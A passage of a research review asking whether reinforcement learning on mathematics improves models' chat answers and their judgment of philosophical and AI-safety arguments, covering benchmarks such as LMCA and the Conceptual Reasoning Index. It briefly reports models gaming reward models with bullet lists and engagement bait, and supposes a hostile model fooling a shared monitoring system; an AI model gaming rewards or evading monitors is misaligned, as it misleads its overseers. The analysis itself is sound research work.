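The pessimistic conclusion comes from comparing SimpleRL-Zoo with models tuned for conversation. SimpleRL-Zoo did far better than its own base model, and in creative writing it did about as well as the model trained on chat.

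*Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery* (Cai, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports a very different result with the same base model and mathematics problems from the same collection. Its mathematics-only model reached 77.2% on MATH500 but only 4.4 on AlpacaEval 2, no better than Bhaskar and colleagues' score for the untrained model. Doubling the training raised that score to 7.5. In creative writing, the mathematics-only model scored 32.7, compared with 41.7 for a model trained only on chat.

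Mathematical skill is unlikely to explain a 31-point gap between two models with the same origin and such similar training. Formatting details may explain more of it. For example, Cai and colleagues found that enforcing the tags around a model's reasoning and reply more strictly during mathematics training changed how well the model did after later training on chat.

In *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B-Base on 10,000 mathematics problems, which raised its average score on five instruction-following tests, including AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, from 9.6 to 22.6. RL on open-ended prompts, with rewards based on reference answers, raised the average to 31.1. SFT on 10,000 answers by GPT-4o-mini raised it to 26.7, so imitating good answers improved the model more than mathematics did.

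Another copy, trained on open-ended prompts with random scores, reached only 11.0, so running RL without informative scores is not enough. But the comparison can't separate better reasoning from better answering habits, because a verifier gives no credit to a response that rambles without reaching an answer.

### Learning to answer at all

A base model may ramble after answering a question or never answer it. In the Riverside experiment, the share of the model's Arena-Hard answers that reached the 4,096-token limit fell from 25.6% to 3.2% after RL on mathematics.

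As a rough estimate, suppose that all the cut-off answers lost but that, if finished, they would have won as often as the model's other answers. The model's Arena-Hard score would then have been about 36 instead of 26.5, so finishing its answers could explain about a quarter of the 37.7-point gain. In the extreme case where all the cut-off answers were also clear losses, which count three times, and all the other results were narrow, the score would have been about 54, which could explain nearly three-quarters of the gain.

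The timing of the gains also suggests a change in the model's habits. After one pass through the mathematics problems, its MATH500 score had already risen by 4 points, but its AlpacaEval 2 score was only 3.0. After five passes, the AlpacaEval 2 score was 27.2, and ten more passes added 2.7 points. Over the same first five passes, the score on HumanEval, the test of simple programming, rose from 7.3% after the first to 81.1% after the fifth. The Riverside team attributes the differences in early scores mostly to how quickly the model learned the response format in each run.

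Formatting can greatly affect a base model's score. The larger Qwen3-8B-Base scored 9.8% on MBPP, another programming test, when the team ran its code exactly as written. Many of its programs contained the two characters "\n" where a line break should have been. After the team replaced these with real line breaks, the same answers scored 43.1%.

Lyu (2026), in *Same Answer, New Box*, measured how much of the apparent gain on multiple-choice tests outside mathematics came from a change in answer format. In one example, a base model ended its answer with "The correct answer is B) 5 m/s", while the mathematics-trained version put the letter B in a box. Both were right, but a grading program that looked only for a box marked the base model's answer wrong. Lyu compared four pairs of 7-billion-parameter models, before and after RL on mathematics. When graded by programs copied from public code,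 the models gained an average of 22.5 points. When graded by a program that recognized either format, they gained 4.0. Pooled over all comparisons, the format change accounted for 82% of the apparent gain, or 77% when independent LLMs read the answers.

SimpleRL-Zoo, the model that scored 35.4 on AlpacaEval 2, was one of the four trained models. But the false gain was smaller when programs also looked for letters in the text, and format accounted for only about 2% of the gain for one 32-billion-parameter pair with a different training recipe. Lyu also did not reproduce any published evaluation, so readers can't simply subtract the 82% from the gains other researchers report.

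An LLM judge grades the whole answer, so it won't miss a correct multiple-choice letter that the model left outside the answer box. It can still give a base model a lower score for rambling, repeating the question or failing to stop. The best way to test whether the gains come from learning how to present an answer, rather than from better reasoning, is therefore to start with a model that doesn't have these problems.

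The Riverside team tested this with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already tuned for conversation. RL on mathematics raised its AlpacaEval 2 score from 20.8 to 23.3 and its Arena-Hard score from 26.0 to 27.2, while RL on chat raised them to 35.1 and 45.9. The small improvement from mathematics is what one would expect if the large gains came from learning to answer. However, the model's MATH500 score rose by only 3.2 points, so it had little new mathematical skill to transfer.

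Runs that trained a model on chat first and mathematics second provide better evidence. Cai and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B in this order. The mathematics stage raised the model's average on three mathematics tests from 54.8 to 60.4 but lowered its average on three tests of chat and writing from 47.9 to 41.0. In the Riverside experiment, the same order lowered the AlpacaEval 2 score from 61.2 to 52.2 and left the Arena-Hard score about the same.

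Some of these losses may only mean that the second stage removed stylistic habits that judges like. The results also vary. One model that Cai and colleagues had trained longer on chat improved on WildBench after the mathematics stage but got worse on AlpacaEval 2. Still, if mathematical skill made everyday answers much better, the improvement should have been easiest to see in these runs.

At least in mathematics, the model improved at reasoning as well as at giving an answer. When the Riverside team sorted its mistakes on MATH500, reasoning errors had fallen from 26.6% to 19.6% of all answers, while badly formatted answers had fallen only from 1.8% to 0.6%. The team did not sort mistakes this way for the chat tests. It also did not train a copy on the same mathematics problems with a reward for any complete, tidy answer, right or wrong. If such a copy also scored about 30 on AlpacaEval 2,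 correct reasoning would have contributed little to the gain.

### What LLM judges prefer

LLM judges can favor long or heavily formatted answers, and the order in which they see the answers can affect their judgments. Reward models have similar biases. Jiang and colleagues found that training with a reward model made responses steadily longer, and Bhaskar and colleagues found that some of their models gamed the reward with bullet lists and others with "engagement bait".

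Answer length is a poor explanation for the gains from mathematics training. The base model's median AlpacaEval answer was 668 tokens long, while the verifier-trained models' medians were about 435. Formatting is harder to rule out. Adjusting for length and markdown lowered the mathematics-trained model's Arena-Hard score only from 64.2 to 62.8, but the team couldn't adjust the base model's score because its answers lacked the necessary data.

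The choice of judge made a much larger difference. When the Riverside team had Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash grade the same answers, the mathematics-trained model's score fell from 29.9 to 8.9 on AlpacaEval 2 and from 64.2 to 32.8 on Arena-Hard. The chat-trained model still did better, with 21.9 and 40.5, so the two models ranked the same under both judges. Gemini never graded the base model, but because scores can't be below zero, the gain from mathematics training on AlpacaEval 2 could be at most 8.9 points with Gemini as judge, compared with 25.6 points with Qwen2.

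Bhaskar and colleagues had people compare answers on WildBench. Like the LLM judges, these readers preferred a model trained to think before chatting over a version trained without thinking. This supports using LLM judges to measure what people like in chat, but it isn't evidence that people would see the same gains from training on mathematics.

### From a preferred answer to a sound argument

People can like an answer that is badly wrong. As an example of their method's results, Cai and colleagues print a reply to a request for famous actors who began on Broadway. The reply is well organized, with headings, dates and achievements, but it wrongly credits Daniel Day-Lewis with a praised Broadway debut as Anne Sullivan, Helen Keller's teacher, and Hugh Jackman with a Tony Award for *Les Misérables*, though he won it for *The Boy from Oz*. Anyone could look up these facts, but a judge with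 no reference answer has to notice the errors itself.

Flaws in an argument about AI risk are often harder to see. Suppose a user asks whether a company could safely run a model that may be hostile, and the answer lists five safeguards and explains each clearly. If all five rely on the same monitoring system, a model that fools that system gets past all five. A shorter, less polished answer that pointed this out would be far more useful, but a judge could easily prefer the longer one for its thoroughness.

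Chat tests also give little credit for recognizing that a question lacks the information needed to answer it. *ICPO* (2026) reports that RLVR-trained models given incomplete mathematics questions tend to answer confidently instead of asking for what is missing. The Riverside tests graded single replies, so they provide little evidence about this behavior. In a discussion of whether a safety plan would work, the most valuable response may be to ask what the plan assumes about the model, but an answer that guesses can look more helpful.

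## Does trained reasoning help a model judge arguments in philosophy and AI safety?

In the most direct published test, switching on a model's thinking mode made almost no difference to how well it judged arguments. The test covered models available in 2025 and used LMCA, the dataset of expert-rated arguments built by Cooper and colleagues. LMCA penalizes a model for preferring a convincing but mistaken objection to a sound one, whereas a chat test can reward an answer for sounding good.

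The researchers' best guess is that companies train models' thinking mainly on mathematics and code, and that this training doesn't generalize to conceptual questions. Their results are consistent with that guess, but also with the possibility that the training improved the models' judgment equally with thinking on and off.

### Grading arguments instead of conclusions

Each item in LMCA pairs a position text, which states a claim or argues for one, with a critique meant to refute it. Experts and the model under test both rate the critique.

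The experts can agree on how strong an objection is without agreeing on whether the position is true. Suppose Alice proposes utilitarianism, and Bob objects that it fails when amounts of well-being are infinite. People who disagree about utilitarianism can agree that this is a sensible objection and that there are more central ones. They can also agree that it becomes nearly irrelevant if Alice has said she is only discussing finite cases. Cooper and colleagues note that few big philosophical debates have ended, although both sides often recognize the same arguments as important.

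The 2025 version contains 951 critiques of 442 positions, which come from books, blogs, magazines, philosophy coursework and other sources. Language models wrote 478 of the critiques. The subjects include AI safety, decision theory, ethics, philosophy of mind and politics. But only a small minority of the items covered areas such as AI safety and decision theory, according to the announcement of the first release, *Conceptual reasoning dataset v0.1 available (AI for AI safety/AI for philosophy)*. The 2025 results are therefore mostly about philosophy and politics.

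Experts give each critique several ratings between 0 and 1. The main ones are:

- Centrality: how badly the position would suffer if the claims under attack were false.
- Strength: how far the critique succeeds in refuting those claims.
- Correctness: what proportion of the critique is true.
- Clarity: how well a careful reader can pin down what the critique means.
- Overall: how good the critique is, all things considered.

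Two further ratings cover irrelevant material and whether the critique sticks to a single issue.

The rubric illustrates the difference between strength and centrality with the position that an AI agent's ability to remember everything makes it *potentially* very dangerous. A critic replies by describing a harmless agent that remembers a lot. The reply may be strong, because it shows that a good memory doesn't always make an agent dangerous. But its centrality is very low, because the position is only that memory can make an agent dangerous. Multiplying the two ratings gives the proportion of the position that the critique refutes, and the overall rating starts from this product.

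To test whether people can agree on such ratings, four experts independently rated the same 52 critiques, and two others rated some of them. They then discussed their differences for seven to eight hours, after which only three large disagreements remained. The raters largely agreed on the strength of one critique even though they held opposite views about its conclusion.

The discussion may have made the raters more alike, so their independent ratings are better evidence. On the 209 critiques that both Cooper and Oesterheld rated, Oesterheld's ratings differed from Cooper's first ratings by an average of 0.139, on a measure that combines the parts of the rubric. GPT-5's ratings differed from Cooper's by 0.208. Cooper and Oesterheld work together and may share assumptions, and Cooper and colleagues accept that other raters might have produced different results.

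Experts found it harder to agree when an argument relied on intuition. One position was that a lack of money doesn't make people less free, because only interference by others can do that. The critique was that it is odd to call someone unfree to walk if their government removed their legs at birth, but not if they were born without legs. Four experts gave the critique overall ratings of 0.35, 0.70, 0.70 and 0.78.

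### An objection that only sounds right

Many philosophers hold that claims about what *is* the case can't, on their own, establish what anyone *ought* to do. One position in LMCA tries to refute this with a short argument:

1. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie ought, morally, to marry Madeline.
2. Everything that Aunt Dahlia believes is true.
3. So Bertie ought, morally, to marry Madeline.

According to the position, both premises are purely descriptive, since the first is that someone holds a belief and the second is that a person's beliefs are true. Yet the conclusion is a moral obligation.

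The first premise only reports what Aunt Dahlia believes. Someone who thinks she is wrong about everything could accept it without accepting that Bertie has any obligation. This counts against the plausible-sounding critique that the premise already contains an "ought".

Another critique is that the "ought" is in the second premise. If all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, and some of them are about what people ought to do, then people ought to do those things, so accepting the premise means accepting moral claims.

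Three experts rated both critiques. The table compares their ratings with those that Claude Opus 4, an Anthropic model, gave the first critique.

| Rating | Experts, first critique | Claude Opus 4, first critique | Experts, second critique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centrality | 1.00 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| Strength | 0.00 to 0.10 | 0.9 | 1.00 |
| Correctness | 0.00 to 0.20 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| Clarity | 1.00 | 1.0 | 0.90 to 1.00 |
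| Overall | 0.00 to 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.95 to 1.00 |

Claude Opus 4 wrote several paragraphs before giving its overall rating of 0.9. It noted that the first premise describes Aunt Dahlia's belief, but then treated the premise as if it asserted that the belief is true. This was one of the model's largest mistakes on the dataset. Cooper and colleagues call it a fairly typical failure, in which a model reaches a wrong conclusion without thinking much.

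A defender of the position could still argue that the second premise doesn't mention any obligation, so giving the second critique full marks comes close to taking a side in the debate. The low rating for the first critique is much easier to defend, because it depends only on the difference between reporting a belief and endorsing it.

### How the test scores a model

The main measure is how closely a model's ranking of critiques of the same position matches Cooper's. For each pair of critiques, the loss is zero if the model ranks the one she rated higher first, the difference between her two ratings if it ranks the other first, and half that difference if it rates them equally. Cooper and colleagues average these losses over the pairs for each position, then over the positions.

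For example, suppose she rates three critiques 1.00, 0.45 and 0.43, and two models rate them as follows.

| | Critique A | Critique B | Critique C | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 1.00 | 0.45 | 0.43 | |
| First model | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.007 |
| Second model | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.183 |

Each model puts one of the three pairs in the wrong order. The first reverses B and C, which are almost equally good, so it loses 0.02, or 0.007 averaged over the three pairs. The second ranks B above the far better A, so it loses 0.55, or 0.183 on average. Weighting the errors this way makes a serious misjudgment count more than reversing two items with nearly equal ratings.

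The measure doesn't account for how high the ratings are. A model that rated the first Aunt Dahlia critique 0.90 and the second 0.95 would not be penalized on that pair, even though its first rating would be badly wrong.

GPT-5, the best model in the 2025 results, had a loss of 0.080, slightly less than half the loss of random ratings (0.173).

### Ten models with and without thinking

Cooper and colleagues compared ten pairs of models on this measure, where lower numbers are better. In six pairs, they ran the same model with a thinking setting on and off. The other four pairs each contain two separate models, one made for thinking and one not.

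| Model | Without thinking | With thinking | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.090 | 0.086 | -0.004 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 0.099 | 0.094 | -0.005 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.098 | 0.112 | +0.014 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.111 | 0.111 | 0.000 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.112 | 0.118 | +0.006 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.146 | 0.135 | -0.011 |
| Qwen3-30B (separate models) | 0.139 | 0.138 | -0.001 |
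| Qwen3-4B (separate models) | 0.142 | 0.149 | +0.007 |
| Mistral Medium and Magistral Medium | 0.145 | 0.141 | -0.004 |
| Mistral Small and Magistral Small | 0.165 | 0.150 | -0.015 |

Thinking did better in six of the ten pairs, worse in three, and tied in one. If thinking had no effect and each of the nine untied results were a coin toss, a split at least this uneven would occur about half the time. With thinking, the average loss across all ten pairs fell only from 0.125 to 0.123.

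The 95% confidence intervals extend between 0.016 and 0.024 on either side of each score, so every change in the table is smaller than the uncertainty in either score. This doesn't rule out a small effect. Both models in a pair rated the same critiques, so an interval for the difference between them could be narrower than these separate intervals suggest. But any effect was small compared with the progress between generations of models. Loss fell from 0.148 for Claude 3 Opus to 0.099 for Claude Opus 4 without thinking, about ten times the improvement from turning on Claude Opus 4's thinking.

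Anthropic's *Claude's extended thinking* (2025) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet became steadily more accurate on competition mathematics problems as it used more thinking tokens. However, the same model did no better on LMCA when it could use up to 10,000 thinking tokens. One would expect this contrast if thinking were a skill specific to the subjects in which companies train it.

### What the switch leaves unchanged

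The models without thinking also reasoned in writing before they gave a rating, because the prompt told every model to think step by step. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes reasoning models as trained to automate this older technique. The comparison was therefore between written reasoning elicited by a prompt and written reasoning shaped by training. If a few paragraphs of reasoning give most of the benefit on short philosophical arguments, a longer chain of thought would add little, even if the training generalized well.

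A more serious problem for the guess is that six of the pairs compare the same model with extended thinking on and off, so both sides could share any benefit from RLVR. Anthropic says that extended thinking uses "the very same model" with more time, and its developer guide, *Extended thinking*, also lists the feature for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. The company used reinforcement learning to train Claude 3.7 Sonnet to think this way, according to its technical documentation, quoted in *Anthropic releases Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking*. The average loss for these six pairs is 0.109 in both modes, so extra thinking time didn't help on average, but this doesn't show whether the training helped.

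The four pairs of separate models are a better test of training, because the two networks in each pair differ. Their average loss was only about 0.003 lower with thinking, which gives the guess some support. However, an ordinary model may also have learned from RLVR indirectly. *The best model for philosophy and conceptual research may be an intermediate training checkpoint* points out that even a model that has not yet had any reinforcement learning has probably learned to imitate the reasoning of earlier RLVR-trained models. The ordinary and thinking versions may therefore differ less in training than one would expect from their names.

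### Reasoning models at the top of the ranking

The full ranking of models is some evidence that RLVR helps. GPT-5 had the lowest loss, 0.080, followed by another OpenAI reasoning model, o3-pro, at 0.083. OpenAI's reasoning models also did better than its non-reasoning models of the same tier.

| OpenAI tier | Ordinary model | Reasoning model |
|---|---|---|
| Full size | GPT-4.1: 0.127 | GPT-5: 0.080 |
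| Mini | GPT-4.1 mini: 0.128 | GPT-5 mini: 0.103 |
| Nano | GPT-4.1 nano: 0.173 | GPT-5 nano: 0.152 |

These gaps are much larger than most of the differences between the ten pairs. But GPT-5 is also newer than GPT-4.1, so other changes between the two releases could explain some or all of the gaps.

A model can do well without a thinking mode. The October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had no extended thinking mode, had a loss of 0.103. It tied with GPT-5 mini and beat o1, OpenAI's earlier reasoning model (0.122). It also did slightly better than its successor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose loss was 0.111 with or without thinking. This difference is small enough to be noise, but adding a thinking mode clearly didn't produce a large improvement in judgment like the one in mathematics. Outsiders don't know how much reinforcement learning on code Anthropic used for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so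 it isn't a perfect example of a model without RLVR.

The models' ranking also depends on the measure. Gemini 2.5 Flash ranked 12th at comparing critiques of the same position, but 24th of 29 models when scored on how far its ratings were from the expert's. Cooper and colleagues published the comparison of thinking and ordinary models only for the first measure, so their results would not show it if thinking made models better at recognizing that a critique is worthless, rather than just worse than another.

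### Whether the test could have detected a gain

Cooper rated 946 of the 951 critiques, and the ranking of models uses only her ratings. A thinking model would therefore lose points for correctly noticing a flaw that she had missed. On the 52 critiques that several experts discussed, her first ratings differed from the group's final average by 0.123, and her double-checked ratings differed by 0.077. Some of her first ratings were evidently mistakes that a more careful look could fix. She also rechecked the ratings on which she disagreed most with the best AI judges, which probably removed some of these mistakes from the dataset.

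Models could also do well on LMCA without understanding the arguments. The researchers' own long critiques are almost always strong, while a disproportionate number of model-written critiques are weak, so Cooper and colleagues suspect that a model could score well just by noticing differences in style. If models relied on such cues, more reasoning about the arguments would not improve their scores much.

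At least one newer model appears to have the opposite problem. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* reports how Alibaba's Qwen 3.6-27B, before any training on LMCA, rated critiques that an expert had given 0.1 or less. Qwen gave the human-written critiques an average of 0.62 and the model-written ones 0.72. It gave 0.9 or more to 10% of the human-written critiques and 29% of the model-written ones. So Qwen did not treat the style of other models as a warning sign, and may have mistaken fluent writing for good argument. But the researchers had used AI judges to select some of the model-written critiques, including some that those judges had overrated, so the model-written critiques may be harder to judge.

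The models may also have had useful reasoning skills but failed to use them. Cooper and colleagues found that worked examples in the prompt could make models reason much more thoroughly and avoid some of their mistakes. In mathematics, a model under training gets no credit for a wrong answer, however plausible it seemed, so it learns to check its work. The first Aunt Dahlia critique looks like a familiar and correct objection, so a model may not check it. On this explanation, models could carry the skill of checking over to philosophy without the habit of using it.

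### Thinking and judging in other subjects

Tests of AI judges in other subjects suggest that thinking helps most when there is something definite to verify. In *Reasoning Is Not Free*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had three small Qwen3 models choose the better of two responses, with thinking on and off, and compared their choices with a reference label. Thinking improved accuracy most in mathematics and coding. It helped little on knowledge or safety questions, and sometimes reduced accuracy. The safety questions in such tests are mostly about how a model handles harmful requests rather than arguments about AI risk.

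In individual cases, the researchers found that thinking helped with checking intermediate steps and hurt when it introduced irrelevant considerations. They conclude that problem-solving skills transfer effectively to judging, but most of the transfer they found was from solving mathematics and coding problems to judging other models' work in the same subjects. Those skills would also have to transfer to a new subject to help a model judge philosophical arguments.

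Other results are more favorable to thinking. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) reports that thinking models judged more accurately than ordinary ones, even when the ordinary models had extra help such as examples and rubrics. *Multi-Crit* (2025), which tests judges that handle both images and text, found that thinking improved how well models with 8 billion parameters judged open-ended answers, though less than it improved their judgments of checkable reasoning. Larger models benefited little, and thinking could amplify their biases.

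The LMCA results weakly suggest the same pattern. Thinking helped Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and the small Mistral pair most, and their ordinary versions had the highest losses of the ten. Some of this may be chance, because a model that scores badly through bad luck will tend to do better on any second test. The small Qwen3-4B pair is also an exception, since its thinking version did worse.

### The missing repeat on newer models

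The LMCA paper is dated September 2025 but was not posted to a public preprint server until July 2026. No one seems to have published the same comparison for models released in 2026. Cooper and colleagues have since expanded the dataset to 1,461 critiques, but they ran every model in their 2026 index at maximum effort. According to Epoch AI, a research organization that republishes the scores, the index also uses a new scoring method. It is based on the correlation between a model's ratings and the experts' average, so the newer scores can't be compared directly with the 2025 losses. Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues also used LMCA in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026), but as one of several tests of models they had trained to avoid risky choices.

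The closest thing to a replication is a small evaluation in *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge*, which compared ratings with and without written reasoning. Claude Opus 4.8 had a loss of 0.0651 when it gave only a number, with extended thinking off, and 0.0501 when it reasoned first, a reduction of about 23%. Reasoning reduced Qwen 3.6-27B's loss by about 8%, from 0.1082 to 0.0997. The paper gives no margins of error for these figures.

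Averaging more ratings reduces random error, but this is unlikely to explain Claude's gain, because the researchers averaged eight of its quick ratings and only three of its ratings with reasoning. The result suggests that writing out reasoning can help a strong model judge philosophical arguments, but it doesn't show that RLVR made the reasoning better. To show that, the researchers would also have to test Claude with extended thinking off and a prompt to think step by step, as Cooper and colleagues did in 2025.

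## What do rising scores on conceptual tests since 2024 show?

AI models have become much better at judging conceptual arguments since late 2024, the same period in which companies adopted RLVR. The timing makes it plausible that RLVR helped. But companies also changed nearly everything else about their models then, so we can't tell from comparing finished models which change caused the improvement.

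The broadest measure of the improvement is the Conceptual Reasoning Index (CRI), which Cooper and colleagues at Anthropic and the AI safety organization Redwood Research released in August 2026. LMCA makes up 60% of the score. A consistency test called ACCoRD and a decision-theory test called DTBench make up 20% each.

### Three tests in one index

According to Epoch AI, the LMCA score is the correlation between a model's ratings and the experts' ratings, multiplied by 100. Unlike the loss used in 2025, it also compares critiques of different positions, so a model has to rate a weak objection to one position below a strong objection to another. A model that rated every critique 0.2 too high would lose no points. Because the experts' own ratings are noisy, Cooper and colleagues expect even the best possible judge to score only about 85.

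ACCoRD (Assessment of Consistency in Conceptual Reasoning Domains) tests whether a model's opinions fit together. For example, two claims can't be more likely to be true together than one of them is alone, so a model's probabilities should satisfy

$$P(A) \ge P(A \text{ and } B)$$

Suppose A is the claim that moral facts exist whatever anyone believes, and B is the claim that advanced AI systems will discover them. If one copy of a model gives A a probability of 30%, and another copy gives A and B together 40%, the model is inconsistent, because A and B together can't be more probable than A alone. We can tell this without knowing whether moral facts exist. Language models wrote nearly 14,000 of these tests, of 18 types, and the index uses the 567 that the researchers checked and approved.

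A model that answered 50% to every question would never break this particular rule, and a model can also be consistently wrong. Inconsistent answers are therefore stronger evidence of bad reasoning than consistent answers are of good reasoning.

DTBench (Decision Theory Benchmark) has 407 scored multiple-choice questions. In each, an agent's choice is evidence about what others will do or have done, because the others are copies of the agent or have predicted its behavior. A question in this style could assign payoffs to the two copies of a model that bargain for rival companies. Each copy gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both cheat. If only one cheats, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. The copies make the same choice with probability *p*.

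Evidential decision theory treats a choice as evidence of what the other copy will do. Under this theory, cooperating has an expected payoff of 3*p* and cheating has an expected payoff of *p* + 5(1 − *p*), so the theory recommends cooperating if *p* is greater than 5/7, or about 71%. People who reject the theory can still agree that it recommends this.

Another 130 DTBench questions ask for the model's own recommendation. One topic is Newcomb's problem, in which taking a small guaranteed sum is strong evidence that a reliable predictor has withheld a much larger one. The index excludes these questions because they have no agreed answers.

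If a model reached the estimated ceiling of 85 on LMCA and 100 on each of the other two tests, its index score would be 0.6 × 85 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100, or 91.

### How far scores have risen

As of August 10, 2026, Claude Opus 5 had the highest score, 73.6, with a margin of error of 2.1 points. Scores had risen roughly linearly since late 2024 and showed no sign of flattening. The trend is based on each company's most generally capable model at release, not its best model on conceptual questions.

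Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 answered 98% of DTBench's questions correctly, so the benchmark is nearly solved. Guessing would score 40%. If the index rescales scores linearly so that guessing counts as zero, 98% becomes about 97 out of 100. A model that went from guessing to this level would gain 19 points on the whole index even if it got no better at judging arguments.

Scores on DTBench may have risen quickly because its questions have right answers. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) argues that short, text-only, easily graded problems that experts can solve no longer challenge leading models in science, mathematics or code. DTBench consists of such problems. Near-perfect scores on it are therefore evidence of the kind of transfer that mathematics training produced in science and programming, but weaker evidence of transfer to questions without an answer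 key.

Even so, DTBench can't explain all of Claude Opus 5's score of 73.6. Full marks on both of the smaller tests would contribute 40 points, so the model must have scored at least 56 on LMCA to get the other 33.6.

The 2025 results for LMCA give a better idea of when the improvement in judgment began. The table lists some of the losses Cooper and colleagues reported, ordered by the date of each model version. Lower is better, and random ratings had a loss of 0.173.

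| Model | Version | Thinking mode | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | November 2023 | None | 0.158 |
| GPT-4 (preview) | January 2024 | None | 0.152 |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | None | 0.148 |
| GPT-4o | August 2024 | None | 0.146 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | October 2024 | None | 0.103 |
| o1 | December 2024 | On | 0.122 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | Off | 0.111 |
| o3 | April 2025 | On | 0.094 |
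| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | Off | 0.099 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | On | 0.080 |

Until August 2024, these models did only modestly better than random ratings and improved slowly. A year later, the loss had fallen by almost half. This timing is roughly what one would expect if RLVR were responsible.

However, the largest improvement came between two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, neither of which had a thinking mode. The researchers' other measure is a loss that scores how far a model's ratings are from the expert's. On this measure, the June 2024 version scored 0.357, about the same as Claude 3 Opus, and the October version scored 0.290. Anthropic changed something in those four months that made the model much better at judging arguments. It could have been reinforcement learning on code, but it could equally have been better example answers or different preference training.

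General capability rose over the same period. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024, the best score has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. The difference suggests that RLVR contributed a lot to general scores, which depend partly on mathematics and coding tests. But non-reasoning models improved too, so something other than long private reasoning also improved models.

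### What else changed between releases

StepFun's report on a single model, *Step 3.5 Flash*, illustrates how many parts of training a company adjusts at once. StepFun trained the base model on 17.2 trillion tokens of text, then on synthetic data to strengthen its reasoning and ability to work as an agent. After supervised fine-tuning, the company trained specialist versions for different subjects and taught a single model to reproduce their skills. If the next StepFun model judged arguments better, outsiders could hardly tell whether reinforcement learning or one of these other steps had caused the improvement.

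LMCA scores can also rise substantially without any RLVR. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* reports training Qwen 3.6-27B to predict an expert's ratings, using only 262 critiques in the longest run. The model's loss on unseen critiques fell from 0.111 to 0.053. This is one run on one split of the data, but the drop is larger than the drop from GPT-4o to Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

In the researchers' main experiments, which were shorter, most of the gain came from models no longer overrating bad critiques. The researchers conclude that models can already judge arguments better than they normally do. A company could therefore greatly raise its model's LMCA score if some new part of training happened to make the model give lower ratings to fluent but nonsensical arguments.

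Recent models can also usually think for much longer than those from 2024, and the CRI tests every model at maximum effort, so some of the rise in scores may come from more computation per answer. Removing this effect would require giving old and new models the same number of tokens, but many of the older models were never trained to use a large number well.

### Whether mathematical and conceptual scores rise together

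If RLVR improved both kinds of reasoning, models better at mathematics should usually be better at conceptual questions. Conceptual scores do at least tend to follow general capability. In the 2025 LMCA results, newer models usually beat older ones of the same tier, and larger models usually beat smaller ones of the same generation. Cooper and colleagues note that the LMCA ranking also resembles others, including one by Artificial Analysis that combines many benchmarks. For example, o1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 rank in the same order on LMCA and Epoch's index.

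Models that do well on one test tend to do well on others. When Epoch AI compared how benchmarks rank the same models, the median rank correlation was 0.79 for two tests of the same kind, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for tests of different kinds. (A correlation of 1 would mean identical rankings, and 0 would mean no relationship.) *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) analyzed data on 39 models released between 2019 and 2025 and found that all 28 correlations among eight of the benchmarks were positive.

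These results make it hard to accept the strong claim in *A Basic Case Against Differentially Accelerating Conceptual Reasoning* (williawa, 2026) that weakness at conceptual reasoning is "almost orthogonal to overall capabilities". If conceptual reasoning were nearly independent of general capability, it would probably not have improved so steadily as companies made their models more capable overall.

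The relationship is far from exact, though. In August 2026, Claude Fable 5, Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 and Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash were their companies' best models on many outside benchmarks, but none was its company's best on the CRI. Fable 5, for example, was better than Opus 5 at other tasks but not at those in the CRI.

That is some evidence against strong transfer, because two models from one company probably have more in common than models from different companies. But small gaps could be due to chance. Fable 5 also refused some questions, and the researchers used Opus 5's answers in their place, so Fable 5's score partly reflects Opus 5's performance.

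A model can get better at solving mathematical problems without getting better at noticing flawed ones. The Decoder's *New math benchmark reveals AI models confidently solve problems that have no solution* describes SOOHAK, a test by 64 mathematicians that includes 340 very hard problems and 99 deliberately flawed ones. Gemini 3 Pro did best on the hard problems, at 30%. GLM-5, an openly available model, did best at pointing out flaws, at just under 50%. Giving models more time helped them solve problems but did not help them recognize that a problem had no answer. This matters for philosophy because a large part of it is noticing that a question rests on a bad assumption.

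### Moral reasoning that mathematics scores did not predict

The strongest evidence against a common skill comes from *MoReBench* (2025), by Chiu and colleagues. They collected 1,000 moral dilemmas in which either a person asks for advice or an AI system has to act. In one, a research system could get scarce medicine to sick children by bending the rules on reporting. Fifty-three people with expertise in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 criteria for good reasoning about the dilemmas. Each criterion has a weight from -3 to +3, based on how much meeting it would improve or damage an answer.

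Like LMCA, MoReBench is meant to reward good reasoning whatever its conclusion. To test this, the researchers had experts write strong arguments for opposite choices in 30 of the dilemmas. The two sets of arguments averaged 0.53 and 0.55, a difference that was not statistically significant.

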